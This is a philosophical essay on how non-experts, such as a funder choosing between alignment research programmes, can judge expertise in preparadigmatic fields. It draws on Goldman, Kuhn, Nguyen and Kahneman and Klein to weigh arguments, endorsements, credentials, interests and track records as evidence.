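# Recognizing genuine expertise in fields without agreed standards of success

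## Experts, novices and fields without agreed standards

People depend on experts for most of what they know about medicine, engineering, law and science, and they can rarely check the advice themselves. Philosophers and social scientists have long asked how a novice can tell a real expert from someone who merely passes for one. Novices can often judge by results, such as whether patients recover, bridges stay up or forecasts come true. This is much harder in fields where the experts disagree about what a good result would look like. One such field is AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, and some of its potential experts are now AI systems themselves.

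### A funder's choice

Suppose a foundation can fund one long research programme in AI alignment, and the funder choosing it has no training in the field. Two people apply. A theorist wants to work out mathematically what it means for a system to have a goal, arguing that nobody can make a system's goals safe without knowing what a goal is. An experimentalist wants to train language models under conditions that may produce bad behaviour, measure how often it appears, and test remedies. The theorist thinks the experiments describe today's models and will reveal little about far more capable ones, while the experimentalist thinks no observation could correct the theorist's definitions. Both have publications and respected colleagues who take their side. An AI system that has processed both proposals and most of the literature then offers to judge between them. The funder must now assess the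 AI system's expertise as well as the applicants'.

The AI system's offer is plausible. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a stage of automated research where AI agents generate new research paradigms and metrics, while people evaluate the output and decide where resources go. Funders would still have to judge research, but AI agents would produce much of it.

Much alignment research consists of experiments on existing models, in which researchers train a model, look for behaviour its developers did not intend, and try to remove it or detect it early. Other researchers prove theorems about idealised agents. A good deal of the field is conceptual alignment research, which neither experiment nor formal proof can check. It includes arguments about what a much more capable system would pursue, or about whether a safety plan could fail in some unforeseen way.

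### What makes someone an expert

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) defined an expert in a domain as someone who meets three conditions. The first is having more true beliefs about the domain, or fewer false ones, than the vast majority of people. The second is having a substantial body of true beliefs in absolute terms, since doing better than a badly misinformed public is not enough. Goldman conceded that this threshold is vague. The third is the skill to use this knowledge to answer new questions correctly.

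The definition does not depend on reputation. Goldman calls someone a reputational expert if many people believe they are an expert, rightly or wrongly. Grundmann's survey, also titled *Experts*, uses unrecognised geniuses and charlatans to show that expertise and reputation can occur separately. It also compares Ptolemy with the phrenologist Franz Gall. Ptolemy was an expert astronomer by the standards of his time, although he did not know that the earth goes round the sun, but Gall was never an expert on personality, because the shape of a skull does not reveal it. Two well-regarded alignment researchers could both fail to be experts, as Gall did, and the truth-linked account does not guarantee that a field has any experts.

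A definition of expertise that only counts true beliefs would include people who have merely memorised them. *On What It Takes to Be an Expert* (Croce 2019) imagines a ski instructor, Denny, who helps his brother cheat in a physiology exam. The exam draws 100 multiple-choice questions from a pool of 10,000 that candidates receive beforehand, and Denny memorises all 10,000 answers. He now has far more true beliefs about physiology than most people, yet he is plainly not a physiologist. The example is less of a problem for Goldman's full definition of 2001, because Denny would be unable to handle a question from outside the pool. A similar problem arises with the AI system in the funder's case, which may have been trained on nearly everything that alignment researchers have published, so questions taken from that literature would not distinguish expertise from very good recall.

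On Croce's own account, an expert is someone who can contribute to the progress of a discipline. This takes a better understanding of the field than most people have, including a grasp of how its claims connect, and research virtues such as thoroughness, creativity and perseverance. By this definition, a reclusive chemist who makes discoveries but cannot explain them to anyone is an expert, while a grandmother who can tell her grandson roughly how fish breathe is not.

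This account has counterexamples too. Grundmann describes an expert who can no longer speak or write after a stroke but still thinks clearly about the subject, and he notes that mathematicians have helped biology to advance without becoming biologists. Fileva (2022), in *What Do Experts Know?*, thinks that the ability to contribute is sufficient for expertise but probably not necessary, since a person may understand a subject well enough to teach it at college but lack the creativity for research. Croce's account is still attractive to a funder, who pays for future work. But alignment researchers disagree about what counts as "progress", so the theorist and the experimentalist would each pass the test when judged by their own colleagues and fail it when judged by the other's.

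*Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) also distinguishes contributory expertise, the ability to do a field's work and advance it, from interactional expertise, fluency in the field's language without the ability to do its work. The distinction matters for anyone who meets candidates mainly through what they say and write. Barry Barish, who directed LIGO, the project to detect gravitational waves with kilometres-long laser instruments, had contributory expertise. Collins, a sociologist, acquired interactional expertise by spending years among gravitational-wave physicists.

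In 2000 Collins and Barish argued heatedly over whether LIGO's physicists understood noise well enough to build their 4-kilometre detectors. Collins, who took his arguments from a disaffected LIGO scientist, maintained that work on a 40-metre prototype had not settled the question. Barish answered that the prototype had already come close to the required performance and that the longer baseline was an engineering problem. Collins was able to sustain a technical argument about physics although he was not a physicist. Collins and Evans conjecture that in principle no test of language alone could distinguish such a person from a practitioner. Proposals, interviews and reports are all language, so a funder who relies on them may also be unable to make the distinction.

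### The novice's problem

The funder is a novice, someone who must rely on a field's experts and cannot judge its questions directly. In Plato's *Charmides*, as Goldman recounts, Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. Scientists can assess a colleague by comparing the colleague's opinions with their own, but novices have no opinions on the subject, or none they trust enough to use this way.

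Goldman compares the novice with a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror did not see the crime, but can find out whether each witness was at the scene and has good eyesight. There is no obvious equivalent of an eyesight test for a claim about how future AI systems will behave. Listening to the theorist and the experimentalist debate helps only a little, because the important premises are what Goldman calls esoteric: people outside the field cannot tell whether they are true. Outsiders are also poorly equipped to judge how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion. The funder turned to experts because they lacked the expertise needed to settle the dispute directly.

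Even with a correct definition of expertise, laypeople mostly cannot tell whether someone has the required beliefs, understanding and independent judgment, as Fileva observes. When experts disagree, she advises laypeople to assume that each side has at best expert opinion, even though one side may have knowledge. This is sensible advice about how confident to be, but it does not help the funder decide whom to fund.

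The philosopher John Hardwig concluded that a layperson's reliance on experts is necessarily blind. Goldman thought this too strong, because a novice who lacks an expert's reasons for a claim may still have reasons to believe that the expert has good ones. He listed five kinds of evidence that could supply them, from the experts' arguments to their track records. Success that outsiders can see is often the most persuasive evidence, but it can decide between rival experts only if those experts agree on which results count as successes.

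### Electricity before Franklin

Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, gave the standard description of fields whose practitioners don't agree on what counts as success. *The Route to Normal Science*, a chapter of his *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, defines a paradigm as a scientific achievement impressive enough to draw a lasting group of researchers away from rival approaches and open-ended enough to leave them plenty of problems to solve. A paradigm gives these researchers shared rules and standards. A preparadigmatic field has no agreed problems, methods or standards of success, so every writer has to build the subject from its foundations and is fairly free to choose which observations to explain. Kuhn remarks that these writers address rival schools in their books as much as they address nature. A school, in this sense, is a group of researchers who share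 a view of what counts as progress and who train and endorse one another by it.

His best-known example is electrical research in the first half of the eighteenth century, when there were almost as many views about electricity as there were important experimenters. One group treated attraction and the generation of electricity by friction as the basic phenomena. It explained repulsion as a kind of mechanical rebound and put off studying conduction for as long as possible. Another group considered attraction and repulsion equally basic but could explain only the simplest cases of conduction. Others started from conduction and thought of electricity as a fluid that ran through conductors, but they struggled to explain many cases of attraction and repulsion. The schools also did not record the same facts. Almost none of the early accounts mention that chaff bounces off a rubbed glass rod after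 the rod attracts it, because the effect seemed mechanical rather than electrical.

One school's partial view, that electricity was a fluid, led to the work that broke the deadlock. Several believers in the fluid tried to bottle it, and in the early 1740s at least two investigators independently arrived at the Leyden jar, a device that stores electric charge. Benjamin Franklin's success in explaining the jar was the most effective argument for his theory, which won wide acceptance although it still could not explain why two negatively charged bodies repel each other. According to Kuhn, researchers added few new kinds of electrical phenomena to their lists in the half-century after 1740. They had begun to take the foundations of their subject for granted and turned to narrower problems with better equipment.

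A patron choosing among electricians in 1740 could not have decided by asking whose theory explained the facts, because each school explained some effects that its rivals did not. Kuhn (1962) argues more generally that schools that disagree about what is a problem and what is a solution talk past each other, because each more or less meets its own criteria and falls short of some of its opponents'. Electricians still wrote books for general readers, but that would not have helped the patron choose. Kuhn associates this accessibility with the absence of a paradigm, so a field may be most readable to novices at the stage when its quality is hardest to judge.

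Historians no longer see Franklin's ideas as a revolution in electrical theory but as one stage in a long evolution, according to *Fluids and forces in eighteenth-century electricity* (2002), a review in the journal *Endeavour*. Kuhn also allowed that such transitions are seldom sudden. This change of view makes it doubtful that there was a clear date after which an outsider could have trusted the electricians as a group. It matters less for Kuhn's account of how the earlier schools differed.

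### Whether alignment is preparadigmatic

Many alignment researchers call their field pre-paradigmatic, a term from Kuhn. Dovetail's *Pre-paradigmatic*, a page by a theoretical research group, gives the usual reason, which is that researchers have no generally agreed set of concepts, theories and methods for making progress. Writing from 2026 supports this. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes enforceable norms to address questions from a series of essays by Nora Ammann, including what counts as evidence in alignment research and how to measure progress. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) discusses three conceptions of alignment and warns that there are more. It recommends that researchers state what they are aligning and by which metric, and that the major conferences assemble separate pools of reviewers for different subareas.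 If reviewers from one subarea cannot properly assess work in another, then expertise in alignment is not a single qualification.

Alignment research also includes many fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria for success and on which reasonable experts may disagree. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* suggests that, as a result, people may be unable to tell whether most alignment research at a given moment is correct or incorrect. Other fields can often fix mistakes after they come to light, but in alignment an overly optimistic assessment could lead a developer to deploy a misaligned system before anyone finds the error.

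The case against the label rests on the experimental side, which has benchmarks and accepted methods. Weak-to-strong generalisation, a line of work that Burns and colleagues began in 2023, is a good example. Researchers have a weaker model label training data for a stronger one, as a stand-in for people who supervise a system more capable than themselves. They then measure how well the stronger model performs despite its teacher's mistakes, using a metric called performance gap recovered:

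(student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the score that the stronger model reaches when researchers train it on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60 percent, the student scores 75 and the ceiling is 80, the student has recovered 15 of the 20 points between teacher and ceiling, or 0.75 of the gap. Different laboratories can compute this number, compare methods and build on each other's results, much as Kuhn's electricians did once they had a common theory. Even Dovetail accepts that people generally agree on the cluster of problems for which the theoretical side is seeking a paradigm.

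The theorist has a serious reply, which is that researchers can compute the ceiling only because they already have the correct labels. Nobody has those labels in the situation that the experiment stands for, and the dispute is about whether the result carries over to that situation. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) takes a position close to the theorist's, that good behaviour in isolated settings is not enough and that alignment requires an understanding of AI that lets people anticipate misaligned objectives.

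Disagreement alone does not make a field preparadigmatic. In 1759 Robert Symmer proposed that electricity consists of two fluids, whereas Franklin had proposed one, and electricians remained divided for years. They soon agreed that no experiment could distinguish the two theories, and both camps continued the same kind of research. The theorist and the experimentalist disagree about which research is worth doing, so they are more like the electricians of 1740. On the evidence so far, alignment as a whole is preparadigmatic, though in some areas researchers share methods and can rank one another's results. The funder could find out whether the experimentalist is good at raising the score on an accepted benchmark, but the field has no agreed way to identify experts on whether a higher score brings anyone nearer to a safe system.

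## Finding out how far a field can be checked from outside

Before comparing the applicants, the funder can find out how much of their field an outsider can check, mostly by asking four questions. Does the field have a test whose result a novice can understand? If not, does another field that has such a test rely on this field's results? Do practitioners work with regular cues and get prompt feedback, so that they could have learned to judge well? Can anyone safely run a decisive test? A novice can reasonably try to answer all four without being able to judge the research itself.

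### Tests that novices can read

Anyone can test someone who claims to be an expert axe-thrower by handing them an axe and pointing at a target. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls a field obvious if it has a test whose result an average adult can interpret. Some tests apply to a whole profession. Passengers cannot assess an aeronautical engineer's calculations, but planes rarely crash, which is a reason to trust the profession and therefore its licences and peer review. Some fields are less obvious than others. Checking an accountant's work, for example, may take some algebra.

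A field is subtle if outsiders can't directly test its experts' work. To most people, a good proof in number theory looks the same as mechanically generated nonsense. Particle physics is subtle too, but nuclear engineers depend on its results, and anyone can see that reactors work. Outsiders can trust the engineers because the reactors work, and trust the physicists because the engineers rely on them.

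The philosopher Philip Kitcher called this kind of inference indirect calibration, though he was describing how scientists assess one another. As Goldman explains, a scientist who has checked some colleagues against her own opinions can use those colleagues' opinions to assess others, so the method starts from her own views on the subject. Nguyen starts from the reactor, which makes the method available to novices but less precise. A working reactor supports the physics that engineers used to build it, but gives hardly any support to a speculative theory that no engineer has needed.

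A cognitive island is a field that is subtle, meaning it has no test whose results novices can understand, and isolated, meaning it has no link to a field with such a test. Only people who already have some expertise in the field can evaluate its experts. Nguyen thinks morality and aesthetics are the most likely examples, but says perfect islands may not exist. High-end finance before the mortgage crash was perhaps so hard to check from outside that it worked like an island for a while, which he suggests calling a cognitive swamp.

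### Regular cues and prompt feedback

Novices who cannot test an expert's judgments can still ask whether the expert had any chance to learn good judgment. Daniel Kahneman long studied errors in intuitive judgment, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and other professionals whose intuitions often served them well. They expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) they agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must offer regular cues to what will happen, and people must be able to learn those cues through long practice with rapid, clear feedback. Larrick and Feiler connect the two conditions in *Expertise in Decision Making*, arguing that experience can provide accurate feedback only if the task is predictable.

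Some nurses in neonatal intensive care, for example, could detect life-threatening infections in infants before blood tests came back positive, although at first they could not describe how. Researchers identified the cues by interviewing the nurses about specific incidents, and some of these cues had not yet appeared in the medical literature. Long-term political forecasting has no such cues, and the experts in Philip Tetlock's fifteen-year study did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Feedback can also mislead. An early twentieth-century physician kept correctly predicting which patients on his ward would develop typhoid because he was spreading the disease himself by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands.

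Shanteau (1992) argued in *Competence in experts* that researchers reached conflicting conclusions about experts because they studied different fields. Decision researchers mostly studied behavioural fields such as clinical psychology, while cognitive scientists mostly studied static ones such as physics. According to Kahneman and Klein's summary of the evidence he reviewed, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, livestock judges and insurance analysts showed real expertise, but experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts performed poorly.

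Nurses, physicians and auditors were on both lists because they were expert at some of their tasks and not at others. Auditors who are good with accounts receivable, for example, may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and believe it is the rule. Kahneman also thinks it helps explain overconfidence. Professionals may become confident because they get ample feedback on their short-term judgments, then make long-term judgments on which the feedback is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". A candidate's confidence is therefore weak evidence of expertise, and the funder would learn more by asking which of the candidate's past judgments had a clear result.

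Good conditions do not guarantee skill. Baseball scouts had plenty of opportunity to learn, yet they often gave too much weight to a player's appearance. The two conditions concern intuition, so people can still have knowledge in fields that don't meet them. A mathematician, for example, can prove a theorem without ever having had quick feedback on a hunch. But someone who funds a long research programme is also paying for the researchers' hunches about which problems matter and which approaches will work.

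### Tests that are unsafe to run

Sometimes researchers know which test would be decisive but cannot run it because a failure would do too much damage. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026), a note for colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to patients tests it directly, but patients may die if it fails. Testing it in a petri dish is safe but may not show what it does to patients.

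Researchers working to make AI systems more capable can often get fairly direct and fairly safe feedback, since a good research idea eventually improves benchmark results. Alignment researchers might not have this option, because they cannot deploy a misaligned superintelligence, observe the catastrophe and then correct the system. They could ask reviewers whether the research looks good, but optimising for that might produce research that merely looks good. Griffin leaves open whether alignment has tasks with safe and reasonably direct feedback, and regards this as a crux for whether automated alignment research can keep up with capabilities research.

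Alignment researchers use proxies, such as tests of a model's honesty or measurements of its internal workings, and someone must judge how far the results apply to the system that matters. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on the correct answers. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, but people are still good at judging some of them. For example, most people can see whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they can't say exactly what makes the answer correct.

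Fuzzy tasks are hard to supervise when human judgment of the output is systematically flawed. The paper's examples include deciding what proxy results imply about a much more capable system. Reviewers of such tasks can all agree and still be wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through a medium, the luminiferous ether, despite a lack of evidence for it. They abandoned the idea only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. They could correct the mistake because their experiments were safe to run.

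Most research projects contain both crisp and fuzzy tasks. The experimentalist's code and the theorist's proofs are crisp, but it is a fuzzy question whether the code is relevant to future systems, or whether the definition of a goal in the proofs fits the systems people will build. So it makes more sense to ask the four questions about particular claims than about a whole research programme.

### Four fields compared

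The answers differ widely between weather forecasting, psychotherapy and the two kinds of alignment research.

| Field | Test a novice can read | Link to a field with such a test | Regular cues and prompt feedback | Safe decisive test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasting | Yes | Not needed | Yes for temperature and rain, less so for hail | Yes |
| Psychotherapy | In part | In part, through clinical trials | Better in the short term than the long term | Usually |
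| Experimental alignment | For results on current models | Yes, to software engineering | For current models | Not for far more capable models |
| Conceptual alignment research | No | Weak | No | No |

Weather forecasting is the easiest case, because anyone can safely wait a day and compare the forecast with the weather. *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (Stewart and colleagues, 1997) found that forecasts of temperature and precipitation were highly accurate, and that forecasters largely agreed with one another and did better than an operational forecasting model. Forecasters are less successful with hail, so a novice should still check the record for the relevant kind of forecast.

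In psychotherapy, patients can tell whether they feel better but not whether they would have recovered anyway. A trial comparing treated with untreated patients can address this, but it is better for rating a treatment than an individual therapist. Studies of clinicians' judgment have had discouraging results. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared predictions by people, mostly clinical psychologists, with predictions by simple statistical models, and the models were more accurate in almost every case. Lewis Goldberg later asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, and built a statistical model of each clinician's judgments. The models nearly always judged new cases more accurately than the clinicians they imitated. Kahneman and Klein think the only plausible explanation is that the clinicians were too inconsistent.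 These studies concern diagnosis and prediction, so they do not show that therapy fails to help patients.

A funder who cannot program could pay someone to rerun the experimentalist's code and check whether it gives the same numbers. Working software is also some evidence for the engineering methods that alignment experiments share with the rest of the industry. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) is especially optimistic about automating research that people can evaluate through experiments and formal methods, and he hopes this will help with conceptual alignment research. In the paper's online discussion, he adds that researchers still have to interpret their tests, for example to notice that one measurement captures the target better than another. The experimentalist gets plenty of feedback on current models but none on far more capable ones. Kahneman blames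 a similar situation for overconfidence, so the funder has reason to trust the experimentalist about current models and to be cautious about what the experimentalist says about far more capable ones.

Conceptual alignment research has no equivalent of a working reactor, which would show outsiders that it had succeeded. The best way to check it is through experiments, since a conceptual argument sometimes implies a result that researchers can look for in an existing model. Outsiders can therefore check only some of the work. A funder can't avoid judging conceptual arguments by backing only experiments, because whether experiments on today's models matter for later ones is itself partly a conceptual question.

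### Finding advisers on a cognitive island

The philosopher Michael Cholbi argued that moral experts may exist but nobody can make use of them, because the people who need moral advice lack the expertise to tell good advice from bad. He called this the credentials problem. Nguyen notes that the argument, if it worked, would apply to every cognitive island, and he rejects it because it treats people as either complete novices or experts who need no help. Most people who seek advice are somewhere in between. A teacher who must handle a plagiarism case today might defer to a colleague who usually reaches the same moral conclusions, only much faster. Someone who knows he is insensitive about race might ask a friend about a Halloween costume because he has seen the friend judge other moral questions well.

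The reply does not help complete novices, and Nguyen accepts that they cannot identify experts on an island. The funder would have to learn some conceptual alignment research before choosing an adviser this way.

People with partial expertise face what Nguyen calls the agreement problem. If they rate advisers by how often the advisers agree with them, they seem unable to recognise anyone as better than themselves, because agreement adds nothing new and any disagreement lowers the adviser's rating. Nguyen answers that they can also consider how the agreement came about. A student may repeatedly come to prefer her academic adviser's arguments to her own. A friend may explain her intuitions better than she can, or point out details in a painting that she missed but now sees are important. She eventually agrees with both of them, but she also has reason to think they understand the subject better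 than she does.

Nguyen has no such answer to a problem that Sarah McGrath raised about settling disputes. An eye exam can show whose vision is faulty, and both sides of a dispute will accept the result, but morality has no equivalent test. Nguyen calls a generally accepted method of evaluating experts a public licence, and he thinks nobody can establish one on a cognitive island while substantial disagreement remains. His earlier replies don't help because they rely on the evaluator's own judgment. Two people with opposed moral views can each find an adviser who strikes them as perceptive, and neither has any reason to accept the other's choice. Even people who agree on who the experts are may rank them differently, as libertarians and progressives do with economists.

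A private donor could still use his own judgment to choose an alignment adviser. But a government that wants an adviser acceptable to both the theorist's and the experimentalist's supporters needs something closer to a public licence, which it is unlikely to find in the conceptual part of the field.

### Runaway echo chambers

Even a private choice is only as good as the judgment behind it. Suppose that good advisers are right on 80 percent of yes/no questions and bad advisers on 20 percent. Someone who cannot look up the answers picks an adviser by counting how often they agree. On a yes/no question, two people agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance of agreement is

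(c × a) + (1 − c) × (1 − a)

where c is the chance that the chooser is right and a is the chance that the adviser is right. A chooser who is right 60 percent of the time agrees with a good adviser on 0.48 + 0.08 = 56 percent of questions and with a bad one on 0.12 + 0.32 = 44 percent. For a chooser who is right 40 percent of the time, the figures swap. This person agrees with the bad adviser 56 percent of the time and with the good one only 44 percent.

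Asking more questions makes the second chooser more likely to pick the wrong adviser, and more confident when he does. If he compares one good adviser with one bad one and tosses a coin when they tie, he picks the bad one about 68 percent of the time after 10 questions and about 93 percent of the time after 100. If he then adopts the bad adviser's opinions, his accuracy falls from 40 to 20 percent. The next time he chooses, he will agree with other bad advisers on 68 percent of questions and with good ones on 32 percent.

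What Nguyen calls a runaway echo chamber can arise when people use their own beliefs to choose experts, rely on those experts to check the same beliefs, and have no independent way to discover a mistake. This can happen without laziness or deceit. In the echo chambers that Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella described in American conservative media, by contrast, leaders deliberately turned their audience against other sources.

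In this model, a chooser ends up worse off only if he starts out wrong more than half the time, which requires mistaken views and not just ignorance. A novice who guesses is right half the time and agrees with good and bad advisers equally often, so he learns nothing about either, much as Cholbi feared. A chooser who starts out right 60 percent of the time benefits from the same process, because he adopts a good adviser's opinions and rises to 80 percent. Choosers can't tell from the inside whether they are improving or getting worse.

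One way out might be to stop selecting advisers and let everyone's opinions have some influence. Nguyen discusses computer models by Bert Baumgaertner in which this worked only if people's confidence matched their accuracy. Otherwise, the process spread whichever beliefs were most entrenched. Kahneman and Klein found confidence to be an unreliable sign of accuracy, so it is hard to defend assuming that the two match. A few settled answers would help far more. If the mistaken chooser could look up the answers to 20 of the questions, he would find that the good adviser had got, on average, 16 right and the bad one 4.

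## Credentials, endorsements and interests as evidence

Most novices have no settled answers to look up, so they rely on indirect evidence of expertise. Goldman identifies five kinds: the arguments that experts offer, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties (including formal credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. All five are weaker when a field has no agreed standard of success, some more so than others.

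### The arguments that experts offer

The funder cannot check most of the premises in a debate between the theorist and the experimentalist, but can watch how the debate goes. If the theorist answers all of the experimentalist's evidence while the experimentalist leaves the theorist's unanswered, Goldman considers this a reasonable but inconclusive sign that the theorist knows more about the question. Quick, smooth replies are a weaker sign, since coaching can produce them too.

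Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts unless the experts also debate well. A rebuttal that convinces a layperson shows familiarity with the issues and rhetorical skill, which an industry's paid advocates may also have. AI alignment adds another difficulty, because its schools disagree about what counts as an answer. If an experimentalist answers an objection with a measurement from a current model, other experimentalists may think that settles it, while theorists think it misses the point.

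A funder comparing two applicants can at least ask each to state the other's position, and then ask the other whether the statement is fair. An applicant who fails this test probably doesn't know the field well, but passing it shows only that they understand the debate.

### Agreement from other experts

If ten researchers support the theorist and three support the experimentalist, it is tempting to side with the ten. Goldman used probabilities to show when this is a mistake. Let H be the theorist's claim that experiments on today's models reveal little about far more capable ones. The strength of the evidence from one researcher, X, who believes H is a likelihood ratio:

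P(X believes H | H is true) ÷ P(X believes H | H is false)

Suppose X would believe H with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false. The ratio is 4, so a funder who began by thinking H as likely as not should now give it odds of 4 to 1, or 80 percent. If a second researcher, Y, also believes H, the funder multiplies those odds by another ratio:

P(Y believes H | X believes H and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H | X believes H and H is false)

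If Y believes whatever X believes, as a guru's disciple might, both probabilities are 1 and so is their ratio. The odds therefore stay at 4 to 1, however many disciples agree. The ratio is also 1 (0.4 ÷ 0.4) for a follower who adopts X's opinion 40 percent of the time, regardless of whether the opinion is true. Goldman calls such a follower a non-discriminating reflector.

Y's agreement with X supports H only if Y is more likely to agree when H is true than when it is false. If Y is as accurate as X and worked independently, Y is four times as likely to agree when H is true, and the odds rise from 4 to 1 to 16 to 1, or about 94 percent. If Y starts from X's opinion, always accepts it when it is true and catches half of X's mistakes, Y is only twice as likely to agree when H is true, and the odds rise to 8 to 1, or about 89 percent. The opinions of a few independent critics can therefore outweigh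 those of many followers.

Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, replied that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that his formal argument relies on an illegitimate assumption. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain that Coady's objection depends on why one person follows another. People who repeat a meteorologist's forecast may be bad forecasters but good judges of forecasters, and if so, their trust is evidence that the meteorologist is reliable. Coady ended with a qualified defence of siding with the larger number of experts.

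In 2013 the philosopher Jennifer Lackey also rejected the rule that an opinion adds nothing if it depends on someone else's. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* illustrates Lackey's argument with a logic exam in which Chad copies Beth's answer. If Chad first checked the answer, or considered whether Beth was good at logic, his agreement has some value. If he copied it mindlessly, his agreement is worthless, but Lackey can explain this by his irrationality, which means that he was never Beth's intellectual equal. She therefore saw no need for a general rule about dependence.

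Barnett responds with a case where everyone is rational and nobody copies anyone else's judgment. One person judges a chicken's sex by its head movements, while millions judge by its strut. Both methods are 90 percent reliable, and nobody misapplies them. If the one person says the chicken is female and the millions say it is male, an onlooker should think either sex equally likely, because the millions were bound to agree.

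According to Barnett, an opinion adds nothing if the novice could have predicted it with certainty from an opinion already known. This also explains what is right in the two replies. Chad's agreement is informative if the novice didn't know how he would assess Beth. Once the novice knows Chad approved of her, it makes no difference whether he copies her answer or falls ill and misses the exam.

This account is the most useful of the three to the funder, who can ask how predictable an endorsement was. An experimentalist would probably support another experimentalist's programme whether or not it was good. Support from the theorist's closest colleague would be surprising, so it would be much stronger evidence.

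Levy doubts that outsiders can judge independence, because scientists have to rely on one another and the right amount of reliance differs between fields. A biologist, for example, accepts evolutionary theory partly on trust. The funder can still find out who trained or worked with whom, which is enough to decide roughly how much to discount their endorsements of one another.

### Credentials and other appraisals

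Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement. Authorities certify trainees who have mastered what the authorities consider the fundamental methods and basic facts. If the authorities are mistaken, their trainees may have earned their credentials by learning the same mistakes. Goldman cites Robyn Dawes's critique, which raised serious scientific doubts about the expertise of the mental health professions despite their emphasis on credentials.

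American courts faced a similar problem with scientific testimony. From 1923 to 1993, the governing test required the principle behind the testimony to be generally accepted "in the particular field in which it belongs". A court can apply this test easily only if it knows which field that is. Most alignment theorists might accept a definition of a goal that few experimentalists find useful, so the result would depend on which group the court asked. In 1993 the Supreme Court replaced the test with more flexible criteria, which still included general acceptance and peer review.

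Credentials are better evidence of knowledge about what Goldman calls secondary questions than about primary ones. Primary questions are the ones a field's researchers most want to answer. Secondary questions concern the existing evidence and arguments, and what prominent researchers make of them. Lackey observes in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* that people often agree about secondary questions while disagreeing about primary ones. For example, there is no consensus on the morality of abortion, but most people accept that the mother's rights and whether a fetus is a person are central to the question.

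A long publication record in AI alignment is reasonable evidence that a researcher knows the literature, and a doctorate in mathematics is good evidence that a researcher can write a valid proof. Neither is much evidence that the researcher is right about what would make AI systems safe.

### Interests and biases

Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of research reports on new cancer drugs. Thirty-eight percent of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. Some of the gap may have arisen because companies sponsored studies of drugs they expected to do well. Even so, a reader has reason to give less weight to a favourable conclusion when the manufacturer paid for the study.

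Evidence about interests holds up better than credentials in a preparadigmatic field, because novices can often find out who pays an expert without needing an agreed standard of success. But it favours one expert over another only if their interests differ in strength. An experimentalist employed by an AI company has a financial reason to conclude that current methods will be enough, while a theorist who has spent ten years on foundations has career reasons to conclude that they won't. Levy describes the same stalemate over climate change, where sceptics answer accusations of industry funding by pointing out that climate scientists depend on grants and prestige.

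Goldman worries more about biases that affect a whole discipline, because they also compromise the colleagues a novice might ask for a second opinion. For example, researchers competing for money may habitually exaggerate the strength of their evidence to outsiders. Both applicants benefit if the funder believes alignment research is promising. The funder could give extra weight to statements that go against an applicant's interests, such as an experimentalist's report that a favoured method failed on a newer model.

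### Track records

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise, because anyone may later be able to check an answer that only experts can give now. Few people in 2000 could have said whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether there is one. Luck is unlikely to explain an expert's success when the right answer had to be found among countless possible ones, as when engineers worked out how to land a spacecraft on the moon. Experts with verified records can then vouch for the people they train.

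Levy points out that a record may cover only part of what a novice needs to know. Brakes that work well show that a mechanic can replace brake pads, but not that the old pads needed replacing. Similarly, the experimentalist may have a record of removing unwanted behaviour from models, but that record does not show that removing it makes later models safer.

Experts may also disagree about what happened. Some studies attribute at least 10,000 extra suicides and more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths to the 2008 recession, but other evidence suggests that overall mortality tends to fall in recessions. Deaths are among the easiest outcomes to measure, so researchers will probably find it even harder to agree on which past ideas made AI safer. The usable part of an alignment researcher's record is mainly predictions with outcomes clear enough to score.

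A good record can also reflect someone else's expertise. Grundmann imagines Max, who cannot do advanced mathematics but passes on answers from a friend who is a world-famous mathematician. Max is almost always right, yet he is not an expert. He could be useful to someone who only wants answers, but nobody should fund him to do original research.

### Whether novices can use these criteria

In a 2011 paper on science and democracy, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued that citizens can recognise trustworthy experts without understanding the science, often with a simple web search. She thought they could rank people in a hierarchy of expertise, which runs from those with an undergraduate degree through those with doctorates to active researchers and winners of major grants and awards. They can also look for signs of dishonesty, check whether the experts agree, and judge "epistemic responsibility",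 which includes answering critics properly.

Levy agrees that these criteria are appropriate and that people already use them, but he denies that they can help a novice who doesn't know whom to trust. In long-running disputes, both sides usually have impressive credentials. Frederick Seitz, for example, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, became an ally of the campaigners historians have called "merchants of doubt".

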